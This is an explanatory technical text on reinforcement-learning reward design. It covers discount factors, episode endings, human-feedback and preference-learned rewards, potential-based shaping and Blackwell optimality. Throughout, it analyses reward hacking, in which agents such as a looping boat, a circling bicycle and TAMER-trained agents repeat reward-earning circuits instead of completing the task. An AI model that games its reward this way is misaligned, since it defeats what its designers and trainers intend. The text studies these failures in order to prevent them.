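A single learned value for all terminal states can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where an episode could also end in lava or at the wrong door. At γ = 0.99, the terminal state is worth 100 times its per-step reward, so reaching any ending can outweigh the one wrong action that led to it. Both the negative formula and the learned terminal reward converged on poor policies when there were several kinds of ending. The experiments used only three random seeds and the team's own version of the correction, which learned only from fresh experience, so they show a weakness but not how often the original system would fail.

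They recommend the formula that can take either sign. In the idealised case, a wrong action now earns −1, so alternating between wrong and right actions is worth −1/(1 + γ) and never beats finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that this formula also causes a problem early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions. Most rewards are then negative, so the agent learns to end the episode. Both findings can hold because the proof assumes an agent that can already copy the expert up to the last step, which an agent early in training can't do.

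The same bias affects the large models that now control robots. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) warn that positive learned rewards can make a robot stay active and never complete its task. To prevent this, they bound the reward and shift it so that it is always negative. This suits their simulated tasks, where success is the ending that matters. If dropping an object also ended the episode, a negative reward would give the robot a reason to drop it.

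### The boat and the patrol robot under both endings

To choose the sign of a learned reward or whether a goal ends the episode, the designer has to know whether the agent is supposed to stop. With r = 1, R = 100 and d = 11, the same two settings produce these results for a loop the designer wants and one the designer doesn't. The reset is instant, and the agent receives the goal reward every time it reaches the goal.

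| Is the loop intended? | What the goal does | Optimal plan at γ = 0.98 | Optimal plan at γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (boat in a lagoon) | ends the episode | finish, as intended | loop, an exploit |
| No (boat in a lagoon) | sends the agent back | finish repeatedly, as intended | finish repeatedly, as intended |
| Yes (patrol robot) | ends the episode | dock and stop, a failure | patrol, as intended |
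| Yes (patrol robot) | sends the agent back | dock repeatedly, an exploit | dock repeatedly, an exploit |

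## Experiments with rewards learned from people

In the examples so far, a designer or a program supplied the rewards. A person can also supply them live, by watching an agent and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Knox and Stone report six experiments on agents that learn this way in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They varied the discount factor and whether the goal ended the episode, so their results test the thresholds derived above fairly directly.

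A trainer who wants an agent to reach a goal quickly presses keys to approve or disapprove of its actions. Each approval counts as 1 and each disapproval as −1, and the trainer can press a key repeatedly to send a stronger signal. A program called TAMER uses the key presses to build a reward model, which estimates the reward the trainer would give for each action in each state. The agent treats these estimates as its rewards and maximises their discounted sum.

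Earlier projects that learned from human feedback had used unusually low discount factors, but nobody had remarked on the pattern. TAMER used γ = 0, and five projects by other groups used values between 0.7 and 0.9. A sixth used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to about 13 percent of its value.

### Why praise creates loops

People tend to reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

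If most actions earn praise, some sequence of actions that leads back to its starting point will probably earn a positive total reward. Knox and Stone call this kind of positive loop a positive circuit.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away from it. This seems sensible, but stepping back and then forward again earns 0.5 in total. An agent one step from the goal can finish for a reward of 1, or it can step back and forth for ever, which is worth

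(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

When γ exceeds about 0.823, the loop is worth more than finishing, so the optimal agent walks almost all the way to the goal and then turns back.

The trainer could give a larger reward for the last step, but that reward would have to exceed 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99. In Knox and Stone's main task, each step lasted 0.8 seconds and each key press was worth 1, so nobody could have pressed the key fast enough at γ = 0.99. A reward of −1 for each backward step would work at any γ, because stepping back and forth would then earn nothing in total.

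The discount factor has no lower threshold in this example because the trainer rewards each step along the way. In the running example, a short-sighted agent loops because it gets no reward for walking until it reaches the end. Low discount factors can therefore work well with human feedback, even though they fail when the only reward for finishing is far away.

### Nineteen trainers of a simulated car

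In the mountain car task, a car has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. In an earlier study, 19 people had trained agents on this task with γ = 0. Knox and Stone used the 19 reward models from that study, without changing them, to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent learned for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps and was scored on the last 500 episodes.

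At γ = 1, the car never reached the goal within the limit with any of the 19 reward models, which is the worst possible score. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The agents did worse at the task at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, yet they collected more predicted reward per episode with every model.

Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models at γ = 1. Each repeated roughly the same circuit until the episode stopped. The agents had performed well early in training and then deteriorated quickly, so they hadn't simply failed to find the goal. The learning algorithm treated the 400-step cut-off as a real ending, which should favour finishing, but the limit was too long to prevent the loops.

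The advantage of this design is that it varies γ and keeps the rewards fixed. Its weakness is that the trainers had worked with agents that considered only the next reward and might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted agent. The results for discount factors between 0 and 1 also depend partly on the learning algorithm, because another might have found policies with higher returns.

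### Live training at five discount factors

Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so that they could respond to the agent they were actually training. The trainers taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. After every step, the program updated its estimates for the whole grid about 40 times, so the agent's behaviour stayed close to optimal for the current reward model.

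The researchers assigned people at random to one of five discount factors. Training stopped once the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test. Each is the probability of a difference from γ = 0 at least as large as the one observed if the discount factor had no effect.

| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal five times | p-value |
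|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | not stated | not stated |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a chart, so the counts in the table are inferred from their p-values. The groups are small, but the difference between 10 out of 10 and 1 out of 7 is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for a difference between discount factors of 0 and 0.7 is weak.

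Of the 42 reward models, 35 had at least one positive loop, so an optimal agent using any of those 35 with γ = 1 would never reach the goal. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still created a positive loop. All ten models in the γ = 0 group had one, but their agents reached the goal every time because they gave no weight to later rewards.

At each discount factor γ, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than every agent that did. This makes sense if praise creates loops, but would be puzzling if reward simply reflected how well an agent was doing. The ratio that separated the two groups fell as γ rose, so trainers of agents with a higher γ had to give proportionally more negative reward to succeed.

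Some trainers seem to have discovered that punishment worked better than reward when the discount factor (γ) was high. Every trainer in the γ = 0 group gave more reward than punishment, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Most agents at γ = 1 still failed at the task despite the harsher feedback.

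In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone first reported the car and grid experiments and suspected that γ = 0 would generally be best for episodic tasks, but their next experiment led them to a different recommendation.

### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment, but this time reaching the goal returned the agent to the start without ending the episode, as in the running example with a reset. In the example of the trainer who gives 1 for each forward step, the agent then earns 1 at every step by finishing repeatedly, and no loop can beat that at any γ below 1.

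The researchers recruited 25 people for each discount factor and kept 20 to 23 after removing incomplete records and trainers who gave almost no feedback. When reaching the goal did not end the episode, success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 agents reached the goal five times, compared with 5 of 10 when the goal ended the episode. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 succeeded, the highest rate of any group.

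At γ = 1, the figure was 12 of 23. Knox and Stone had expected this group to do worse, because undiscounted totals are poorly suited to tasks that never end. No two groups differed significantly, though the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.0574).

The relation between praise and success also changed with the discount factor. Up to 0.9, more successful agents had received a higher proportion of positive reward, as expected if trainers praise good behaviour.

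This experiment and the earlier one aren't entirely comparable, because they used different groups of people at different times. At γ = 0 the reset can't affect the agent's choices, yet the success rate was lower in the second experiment. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the second group may also have been less skilled.

A later experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to the two versions of the task, both at γ = 0.99. It also added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Reaching the goal or the pit ended the episode in one version (16 trainers) and sent the agent back to the start in the other (15 trainers). Agents were much more likely to reach the goal ten times in the version with the reset (p < 0.0001). This is the study's best evidence that ending the episode caused the failures.

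The pit also rules out an easy way to train a far-sighted agent, which is to punish every action so that the agent heads for the goal to end the punishment. The agent can now end the punishment sooner by falling into the pit, like the agent that drives into the ditch when the step penalty is too large. Knox and Stone rejected all-negative rewards because they wanted trainers to be able to decide which endings were good.

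### What a higher discount factor gains

With the reset, agents at γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 performed about equally well, so the basic task gives little reason to prefer either value. After training, Knox and Stone therefore changed the conditions for the agents that had reached the goal five times.

In the first test, each agent started from each of ten squares off the usual route. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal within 100 steps more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached it from all ten squares. Agents with higher discount factors had also visited more of these squares during training, which may partly explain their better results, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of γ.

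Next, they blocked the shortest route two squares below the goal. Nine of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, which works as long as the trainer has already shown it which way to go. If the route is blocked, it can't give up some reward now to reach the goal by a longer path, whereas an agent with γ = 0.99 can if the trainer's feedback has made the area near the goal valuable enough. Lowering γ thus removes some loops but makes the agent depend on detailed instructions.

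This drawback matters more when conditions change after training. A low γ may be enough for a robot that always follows the same corridor, but a robot that must find its way around closed doors needs to plan further ahead.

### When an agent learns mostly about nearby states

The grid was small enough for the program to update every square many times per step. Larger tasks have too many states for this, so many algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested such an algorithm at γ = 0.99. It simulated 40-step sequences from the agent's current square and updated the estimates along them, which gave nearby squares far more updates than distant ones.

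Reaching the goal still sent the agent back to the start. Agents took an average of 93 steps to reach it for the first time with updates across the whole grid, and 272 with local updates. Agents with local updates were also much less likely to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.0001). The whole-grid group had 22 trainers and the local group had 19.

All the estimates started at zero. Because most feedback was positive, updating a square usually raised its value, while distant squares stayed at zero. Knox and Stone suspect that this drew the agent back to familiar squares. The trainer then had no chance to reward actions near the goal, so the agent could not learn that they were worth more. A step penalty instead pushes the agent toward unfamiliar squares.

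To check this explanation, Knox and Stone took four training records and stopped each as soon as the optimal policy for the learned rewards followed the shortest route to the goal. They then calculated each square's value using both methods. Under local updates, squares far from the agent's past route had often received no update. This supports the explanation but is not a direct observation of agents circling in familiar territory.

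The local method also made fewer updates overall, with a median of 589 per step compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the result, because four times as many updates would have extended its full search by less than one step.

An agent can therefore fail to finish even when finishing is the better choice according to the thresholds. Changing γ or how episodes end may not help if the agent has never learned what the goal is worth. Higher initial value estimates would encourage it to explore, but in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone objected that an agent that explored extensively would seem to ignore its trainers and frustrate them. They later suggested that slightly optimistic estimates might work, but did not test this.

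#### How much the reset still helps

With local updates, Knox and Stone found no significant difference in overall success between agents sent back to the start and agents whose episode ended at the goal. There was some sign of a difference among agents that had completed the shortest route in one of their first five attempts. Later, 7 of 9 got worse when the goal ended the episode, compared with 4 of 11 when it didn't (p = 0.0923). Trainers may praise an agent more after it succeeds, which can create new positive loops when the goal ends the episode.

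The mountain car gave clearer results. Its algorithm also learned mainly from states near the car, but the 19 reward models came from complete drives to the goal. Sending the car back to the start improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per episode at γ = 0.3 and 153 at γ = 0.99. Even with the reset, performance declined above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

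#### When a worse learner does better

In the experiment with the pit, local updates sometimes helped. When reaching either the goal or the pit ended the episode, agents with local updates reached the goal ten times more often than agents with updates across the whole grid (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suggest that the agents with local updates, which were weaker learners, were less likely to find the positive loops.

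If an agent finishes its task only because it has overlooked a loop, a better algorithm or more training could make its performance worse.

These results come from two simple tasks and closely related learning methods. Knox and Stone caution that other instructions, interfaces or ways of converting key presses into numbers might produce different results. The general trend is fairly convincing because it appears in both tasks and matches the calculations, but the specific discount factors at which performance fell apply only to these trainers and tasks.

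### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can also train an agent by comparing pairs of short clips. A program then looks for rewards that explain their choices, usually on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead prefer the clip with better decisions.

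In that case, the program learns something close to an advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all other actions have negative advantages. If the program learned these values perfectly, an agent could use them as rewards without risk from positive loops. Its best possible return would be 0 from every state, so the same actions would be optimal at every γ.

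Learned values can be wrong by the same amount at every step. When both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the value of every step changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether an ordinary step should be worth 0.5 or −0.5. This error matters particularly for loops because the constant, like a step penalty, can decide whether an agent prefers to loop or finish.

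Knox and colleagues propose a test based on the loop with the highest total learned reward. An undiscounted agent that uses the learned values as rewards will never finish if that total is positive, and will finish if it is negative. An agent can avoid this effect by choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state, without adding up future values. On this reasoning, an agent that ignores future values should do better when a task that ought to end has a positive loop, or when a task that ought to continue has only negative loops. In the other two cases, the agent that adds up future values should do better.

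The experiment compared the two agents in 1,080 runs, using 90 small grids, three amounts of training data, two clip lengths, and preferences with and without random errors. The agents' performance differed in 75 runs, 73 of them in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal.

In the remaining 1,005 runs, the two agents performed equally well. The results strongly support the hypothesis within these grids, but they provide little evidence about how often learned rewards cause loops elsewhere. None of the grids had more than ten squares, the agents used γ = 0.999, and a program generated the preferences on the assumption that they reflected the quality of decisions. The hypothesis also came from an analysis of 90 small grids, so the agreement is less impressive than if the prediction had been made in advance.

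The proposed remedy is to let clips continue after the episode ends, with a reward of zero for each extra step. Comparing a clip that ends early with one that doesn't then gives evidence about whether ordinary steps are worth more or less than zero. In 30 larger grids, this moved the value of the best action in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that learned rewards can still have an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode.

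Chat models avoid part of this problem because of how developers use the learned rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that the training methods behind ChatGPT and several similar systems treated each reply as a complete task, which amounts to setting γ = 0 between replies. A model trained this way gains nothing from prolonging a conversation to collect more reward. If a developer instead added up the same rewards over a whole conversation, whether longer or shorter conversations earned more could depend on the undetermined constant.

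## Tests that try to do without the discount factor

Knox and colleagues added up the rewards around an undiscounted agent's best loop to predict whether the agent would finish the task. Designers could apply this kind of test to the rewards alone, before choosing γ. One version counts a loop as harmless if its rewards add up to zero over a lap. Another looks for the best policy as γ approaches 1, where the exact value of γ might stop mattering.

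### Loops that add up to zero

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent received a reward for moving towards the goal and learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe the extra reward as a reward for balancing, and suggest that circling could be optimal if turning towards the goal risks a fall.

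The two accounts call for different fixes. A reward for balancing is a survival bonus, like the one that kept the Walker2D figure standing still, and the designer has to get its size right. A reward for progress creates a loop only if the agent gains more by riding closer to the goal than it loses by riding away. The designer can remove that loop by making the gain and the loss cancel.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

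F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term goes to zero if the episode never ends, and it is zero if the episode ends at a terminal state with a potential of zero. In both cases, every policy gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀), from a given starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

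Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards of these other forms.

At γ = 1 the extra reward is the change in potential, so it adds up to zero over any lap. The zero-sum rule comes from this undiscounted case.

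*ViStep-RL* measures an agent's progress from 0 to 1, as the share of subgoals for which the agent has valid evidence. Let F(φ, ψ) be any reward that depends only on the progress φ before an action and the progress ψ after it. F is loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence of progress values that ends where it began. The paper proves that F is loop-neutral exactly when F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h, which means the reward must be the change in a score based only on progress.

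One direction is the cancellation above. For the other, define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x, and apply the rule to three loops:

- The loop 0 → 0 shows that F(0, 0) = 0.
- The loop 0 → x → 0 shows that h(x) + F(x, 0) = 0, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- The loop 0 → φ → ψ → 0 shows that h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0, which rearranges to the result.

The same reasoning works for states if the agent can get from any state to any other. All routes from a fixed starting state to s must then have the same total reward, and that total serves as h(s). The rule allows any reward for entering a terminal state, such as a finishing reward of 100, because no loop passes through a terminal state.

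### Progress rewards in training

Rewarding the current level of progress at every step, instead of the change in progress, breaks the rule. Suppose a task has five equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is answering. An agent that completes the first four at once and then does nothing receives 0.8 per step, or 25.6 over 32 steps. An agent that progresses steadily and answers on the last step receives 16.5. If only changes are rewarded, the idle agent receives a total of 0.8 and the agent that answers receives 1.

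*ViStep-RL* compared the two rewards on 500 tasks, using a small vision-language model. The model completed 25.8 percent of the tasks after training on changes in progress and 22.6 percent after training on the level of progress, with a 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points for the difference. This is reasonably good evidence that rewarding changes works better than rewarding levels. With no progress reward, the model completed 23.8 percent, which is only six more tasks than with the level reward and too few to conclude that rewarding levels did harm.

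A progress reward can do more damage if it doesn't subtract anything for going backwards. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in small mazes where they could see only nearby squares. One version rewarded agents for getting closer to the goal with no penalty for moving away, as in the first account of the bicycle. An agent can go back and forth between two neighbouring squares in six actions, including turns, and earn about 0.118 per lap. At γ = 0.99, repeating that loop is worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task.

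Potential-based shaping removes the reason to circle, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn. In a maze with lava, agents learned faster when the potential measured the shortest open path to the goal. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear benefit. In another maze, training still failed for some agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrow view. They got stuck in loops and never learned, even though circling was not optimal there.

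*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) found a similar pattern on the mountain car task, where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. With an extra reward for the car's distance from the valley floor, the agent eventually learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the extra reward. The potential-based version of the same reward preserved the optimal policy but didn't help the agent learn. A different potential, based on the greatest distance the car had reached during training, helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

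### When a zero sum isn't worth zero

A discounting agent gives later rewards less weight, so a lap's plain total isn't what the lap is worth. Suppose a two-step lap pays +1 and then −1. Starting with the gain, the agent's return from circling for ever is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ)

This is 0.67 at γ = 0.5 and 0.53 at γ = 0.9. If the agent could leave from the same state for a single reward of 0.6, it would circle at γ = 0.5 and leave at γ = 0.9. The choice switches at γ = 2/3, even though the rewards in each lap add up to zero.

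Longer laps can have much larger effects, because the loss may come long after the gain. Suppose the loop at A in the running example is replaced by a 100-step lap with a reward of +100 on its first step and −100 on its last, and the agent can leave only at the start of a lap. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth 99.4 and walking to the goal is worth 90.4. The optimal agent circles at every γ below about 0.999.

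Potential-based shaping avoids this by putting γ inside the formula. If A has a potential of 0 and every other state on the lap has a potential of 100, then at γ = 0.99 the extra rewards are 99 on the first step, −1 on each of the next 98 steps and −100 on the last. They add up to −99, but their discounted sum is zero because the −1 rewards offset what the agent gains by delaying the −100.

A harmless lap can also have a positive total. Suppose two states have potentials of −10 and −9, with γ = 0.9. Moving from the first to the second gives a reward of 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9, and moving back gives 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0, so the rewards on each lap add up to 1.9. With discounting, circling forever from the first state earns 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10, and going directly to a terminal state earns 0 + 10 = 10. Every plan from the first state earns the same 10, so the shaping gives the agent no reason to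 circle.

The loop reward in the running example can arise in this way. Suppose that staying in A originally gives no reward, reaching the goal gives 100, and γ is again 0.9. If A has a potential of −10 and every other state has a potential of 0, staying in A now gives a reward of 1 per step, and the first step of the walk gives 10. Circling is then worth 10 and walking is worth 44.9, so the difference is still 34.9, as it was before the shaping.

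This loop has the same rewards as the original one, but the agent gains nothing by staying in it, because leaving A brings a reward of equal value. Judging a loop therefore requires knowing what the agent receives for leaving as well as for staying.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) treats reward functions as equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics. Potential-based shaping with a fixed γ below 1 turns a reward function into an equivalent one but changes the total reward around loops, so those totals can't determine which behaviour is best.

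Potential-based shaping can turn a loop's reward from positive to negative. Ng and colleagues recommended choosing a potential equal to the best possible return from each state. At γ = 0.98, that return is 81.7 in A. Staying in A then pays 1 + 0.98 × 81.7 − 81.7, or about −0.63, while every step of the walk pays 0. These shaped rewards are the advantages that Knox and colleagues' program learned from comparisons of good and bad decisions. They make the loop look harmful from the rewards alone, but a designer would have to solve the task for a particular γ to write them down.

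The zero-sum rule is stricter than necessary when the designer knows the environment. At γ = 0.98, the loop in the running example is worth more than the goal only if its reward exceeds 1.63 per step. Raising that reward from 1 to 1.5 breaks the rule, but finishing the task is still optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) derives the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, which is larger than the set of potential-based changes.

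### Why the terminal state needs a potential of zero

After T steps, the total shaping reward includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T). If the terminal state has a nonzero potential, this term depends on when the episode ends, so shaping adds more to the return of some policies than others. The term works like the terminal value V in the patrol robot's task. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) addresses this condition for tasks that end.

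The mistake is easiest to see with a constant potential. Suppose γ = 0.995 and every state, including the goal, has a potential of 200. Each step then adds a reward of 0.995 × 200 − 200 = −1, which is a step penalty of 1. As in the earlier calculation, the agent switches from looping to finishing.

With the goal's potential set to zero, the last step has an extra reward of −200 instead of −1. Looping and finishing then both lose exactly 200 in discounted reward, so the agent still loops, as it did before shaping. A designer who wanted the agent to finish might prefer the version with the mistake, but that version works only because it changes the task, and the same mistake can just as easily make an agent loop. At γ = 0.98, a potential of −50 everywhere, including the goal, adds 1 to every step. The return from looping rises from 50 to 100, while the return from walking to the goal rises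 only from 81.7 to 91.7, so an agent that had been finishing starts to loop.

When the potentials are negative, the correct rule gives the agent a positive extra reward for entering any terminal state, even a bad one, because every terminal state has a potential of zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated this reward for the lava maze with the straight-line potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava brings an extra reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal.

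Entering lava still isn't the best choice, because an agent that keeps walking collects the same discounted total of extra rewards by the time it reaches the goal, and then receives the goal reward too. But an untrained agent has no estimate of those later rewards. With this potential, agents died in lava more than twice as often early in training.

If a time limit only truncates the episode, the last state keeps its usual potential, because the task would have continued. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this with a limit of 324 steps. At γ = 0.99, the term left over from the last state's potential can change an agent's return by at most about 4 percent of the largest potential.

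### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

The cancellation also fails if the designer uses one discount factor in the shaping formula and the agent uses another. Write γₛ for the factor in the formula. The extra reward is then

γₛΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γₛ − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is correct shaping for the agent. The rest is an ordinary reward that the agent receives at each step, and it can create a loop where there was none.

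In the version of the running example where staying in A originally earns no reward, an agent without shaping finishes at every γ between 0 and 1, since it has nothing to gain by staying. The shaping with γₛ = 0.9 adds 1 for each step in A and 10 for leaving. If the agent's own γ is 0.995, staying is worth 200 and walking 105.1, so the agent loops endlessly. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.990, and an agent with a lower γ still finishes with the same potentials in the same maze.

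Using plain differences in potential means setting γₛ = 1. The leftover reward is then (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which rewards the agent for time spent in states with a positive potential and penalizes it for time spent in states with a negative one. At γ = 0.99 this is only 1 percent of the potential per step, but it can add up over the 100-step lap, where the states have potentials of 100 and the leftover is 1 per step.

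The same mismatch can arise in measuring performance, because researchers often train with a γ below 1 and then plot the undiscounted sum of the rewards. In the lava maze, the shortest-path potential is −1 at the start and rises to 0 at the goal. An agent that stands still at the start for all 324 steps collects 0.01 per step from the shaping, or 3.24 in all. One that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 from the shaping and 0.94 from the task, or about 2 in all. The idle agent has the higher total, but its discounted return is about 0.96, compared with about 1.8 for the agent that finishes.

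### Loops that should pay

Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies to the rewards a designer adds. If the original rewards already favour a loop, shaping preserves that preference.

DeepMind described the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward. If they were, the designers could have rewarded changes in a potential instead, and the boat would have gained nothing by circling. If the points were the game's own score, as in OpenAI's account, adding potential-based shaping would have left circling as the best policy, and the designers would have had to replace the score itself.

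Applying the zero-sum rule to all rewards, including the original ones, would remove the lagoon loop. It would also prevent a designer from rewarding a loop that is the whole purpose of the task. The patrol robot earns 1 for each step of its round. If the designer removes that reward to make the round add up to zero, patrolling earns nothing. Docking still earns 100, so the robot docks at every γ above zero. The rule would also forbid rewarding an agent for each step on which it keeps a pole upright, because the cart and pole can return to the same position.

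### Letting γ approach 1

Blackwell optimality compares policies when the agent is almost indifferent to delay, without restricting the rewards. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some value up to, but not including, 1. This avoids both the choice of a particular γ and the infinite totals that appear at γ = 1.

When γ is near 1, a loop that gives a reward of c per lap of k steps is worth about (c/k)/(1 − γ). If c is positive, this value grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the loop eventually becomes worth more than a goal that gives a reward of R once. This happens at or before a γ of about 1 − c/(kR). For example, a loop that gives a reward of 1 every thousand steps is sure to be worth more than a goal with a reward of a million only when γ is within about a billionth of 1.

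If c is negative, the loop's return falls without limit as γ approaches 1, so finishing is better. If c is zero, the return stays finite, and the better choice again depends on the size of R. The value of the two-step lap of +1 and −1 approaches one half. The value of the 100-step lap that gives +100 and then −100 approaches 99, just below the goal's 100. The Blackwell optimal policy for the 100-step case is therefore to finish, even though an agent with γ = 0.99 circles.

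Apart from these zero-sum cases, the test depends only on the sign of the loop's net reward. That sign changes with the step penalty p. This table compares the limit with an agent at γ = 0.995, using the running example without the ditch.

| Step penalty | Loop's net reward per step | Best plan as γ approaches 1 | Best plan at γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | loop | loop |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | loop | finish |
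| 0.99 | 0.01 | loop | finish |
| 1.01 | −0.01 | finish | finish |

Raising the penalty from 0.99 to 1.01 reverses the test's result, even though the environment, the goal and the designer's intent stay the same. The change matters because the penalty stops when the agent reaches the goal. The test also describes real agents poorly near the boundary, because with a penalty of 0.99, the agent prefers the loop only if its γ exceeds about 0.9999.

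So in the limit, the result depends on the step penalty p instead of γ. This helps somewhat, because designers can often justify a penalty by the fuel or time a step uses. But if they added the penalty only to speed up learning, whether the loop beats finishing the task depends on a number they chose for another reason.

### The average reward per step

A related test ignores discounting and compares the average reward per step over an unlimited run. In the running example, the loop averages r, or 1. Finishing earns 100 once and nothing afterwards, so its average after n steps is 100/n, which approaches zero as n grows. With a step penalty of p, the loop averages r − p and finishing still averages zero, because the penalties stop too. The average therefore ranks the two options the same way as the limit whenever the loop's net reward isn't zero.

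Dewanto and Gallagher argue for maximising this average. They regard γ as artificial in environments where it has no natural meaning, and with methods that maximise the average, the designer does not have to search for γ's critical value.

Their argument is strongest for tasks that never end. A patrol robot that earns more reward per step is doing better, and its first hundred steps hardly matter. But a task that ends consists entirely of such early steps. The long-run average reward is zero whether the agent reaches the goal in 11 steps, reaches it in 11,000, or drives into the ditch, so the average can't distinguish success from failure.

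Blackwell optimality can distinguish reaching the goal from driving into the ditch. With a step penalty of 2 and γ close to 1, reaching the goal in 11 steps is worth about 78, while driving into the ditch is worth −2. Dewanto and Gallagher note that average-reward methods can incorporate Arthur Veinott's (1969) family of further criteria, which separate policies that have the same average. These criteria would choose the goal over the ditch and the short route over the long one. They would still choose a loop with a positive average over finishing the task, because they apply only when the averages tie.

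Sending the agent back to the start after each success also makes the average informative, and gives the repeated walk an average of about 9.1. But the test's result then depends on whether the designer added the reset.

### When only the ending pays

The limit works well if the agent can't get any reward before it finishes. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for tasks in which the final action gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every other action gives 0. Any Blackwell optimal policy then has the highest possible probability of success. Among the policies that share this probability, its successful episodes are the shortest on average.

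To see why, suppose that a policy succeeds with probability p(π) and takes L(π) steps on average when it does. A success on step τ is worth γ^(τ−1), which is close to 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1) when γ is close to 1. The return is therefore approximately

p(π) × [1 − (1 − γ)(L(π) − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, episode length matters less, until a policy with a lower probability of success can't make up for it by finishing sooner. If two policies are equally likely to succeed, the faster one keeps a small advantage however close γ gets to 1, and loses it only at γ = 1.

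Suppose there are three methods of answering a question. Two are right 90 percent of the time, one in 11 steps and the other in 6. The third takes 2 steps and is right 80 percent of the time. Their expected returns are 0.9γ¹⁰, 0.9γ⁵ and 0.8γ. Above a γ of about 0.971, the 6-step method is best, as the theorem predicts. Below that, the 2-step method is best. The 11-step method is not best at any γ between 0 and 1.

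A loop can't beat finishing here because repeating it only delays the reward. The running example becomes a case of this when r is zero, and the agent then finishes at every γ between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't cover tasks like the original one, where the agent collects rewards on the way.

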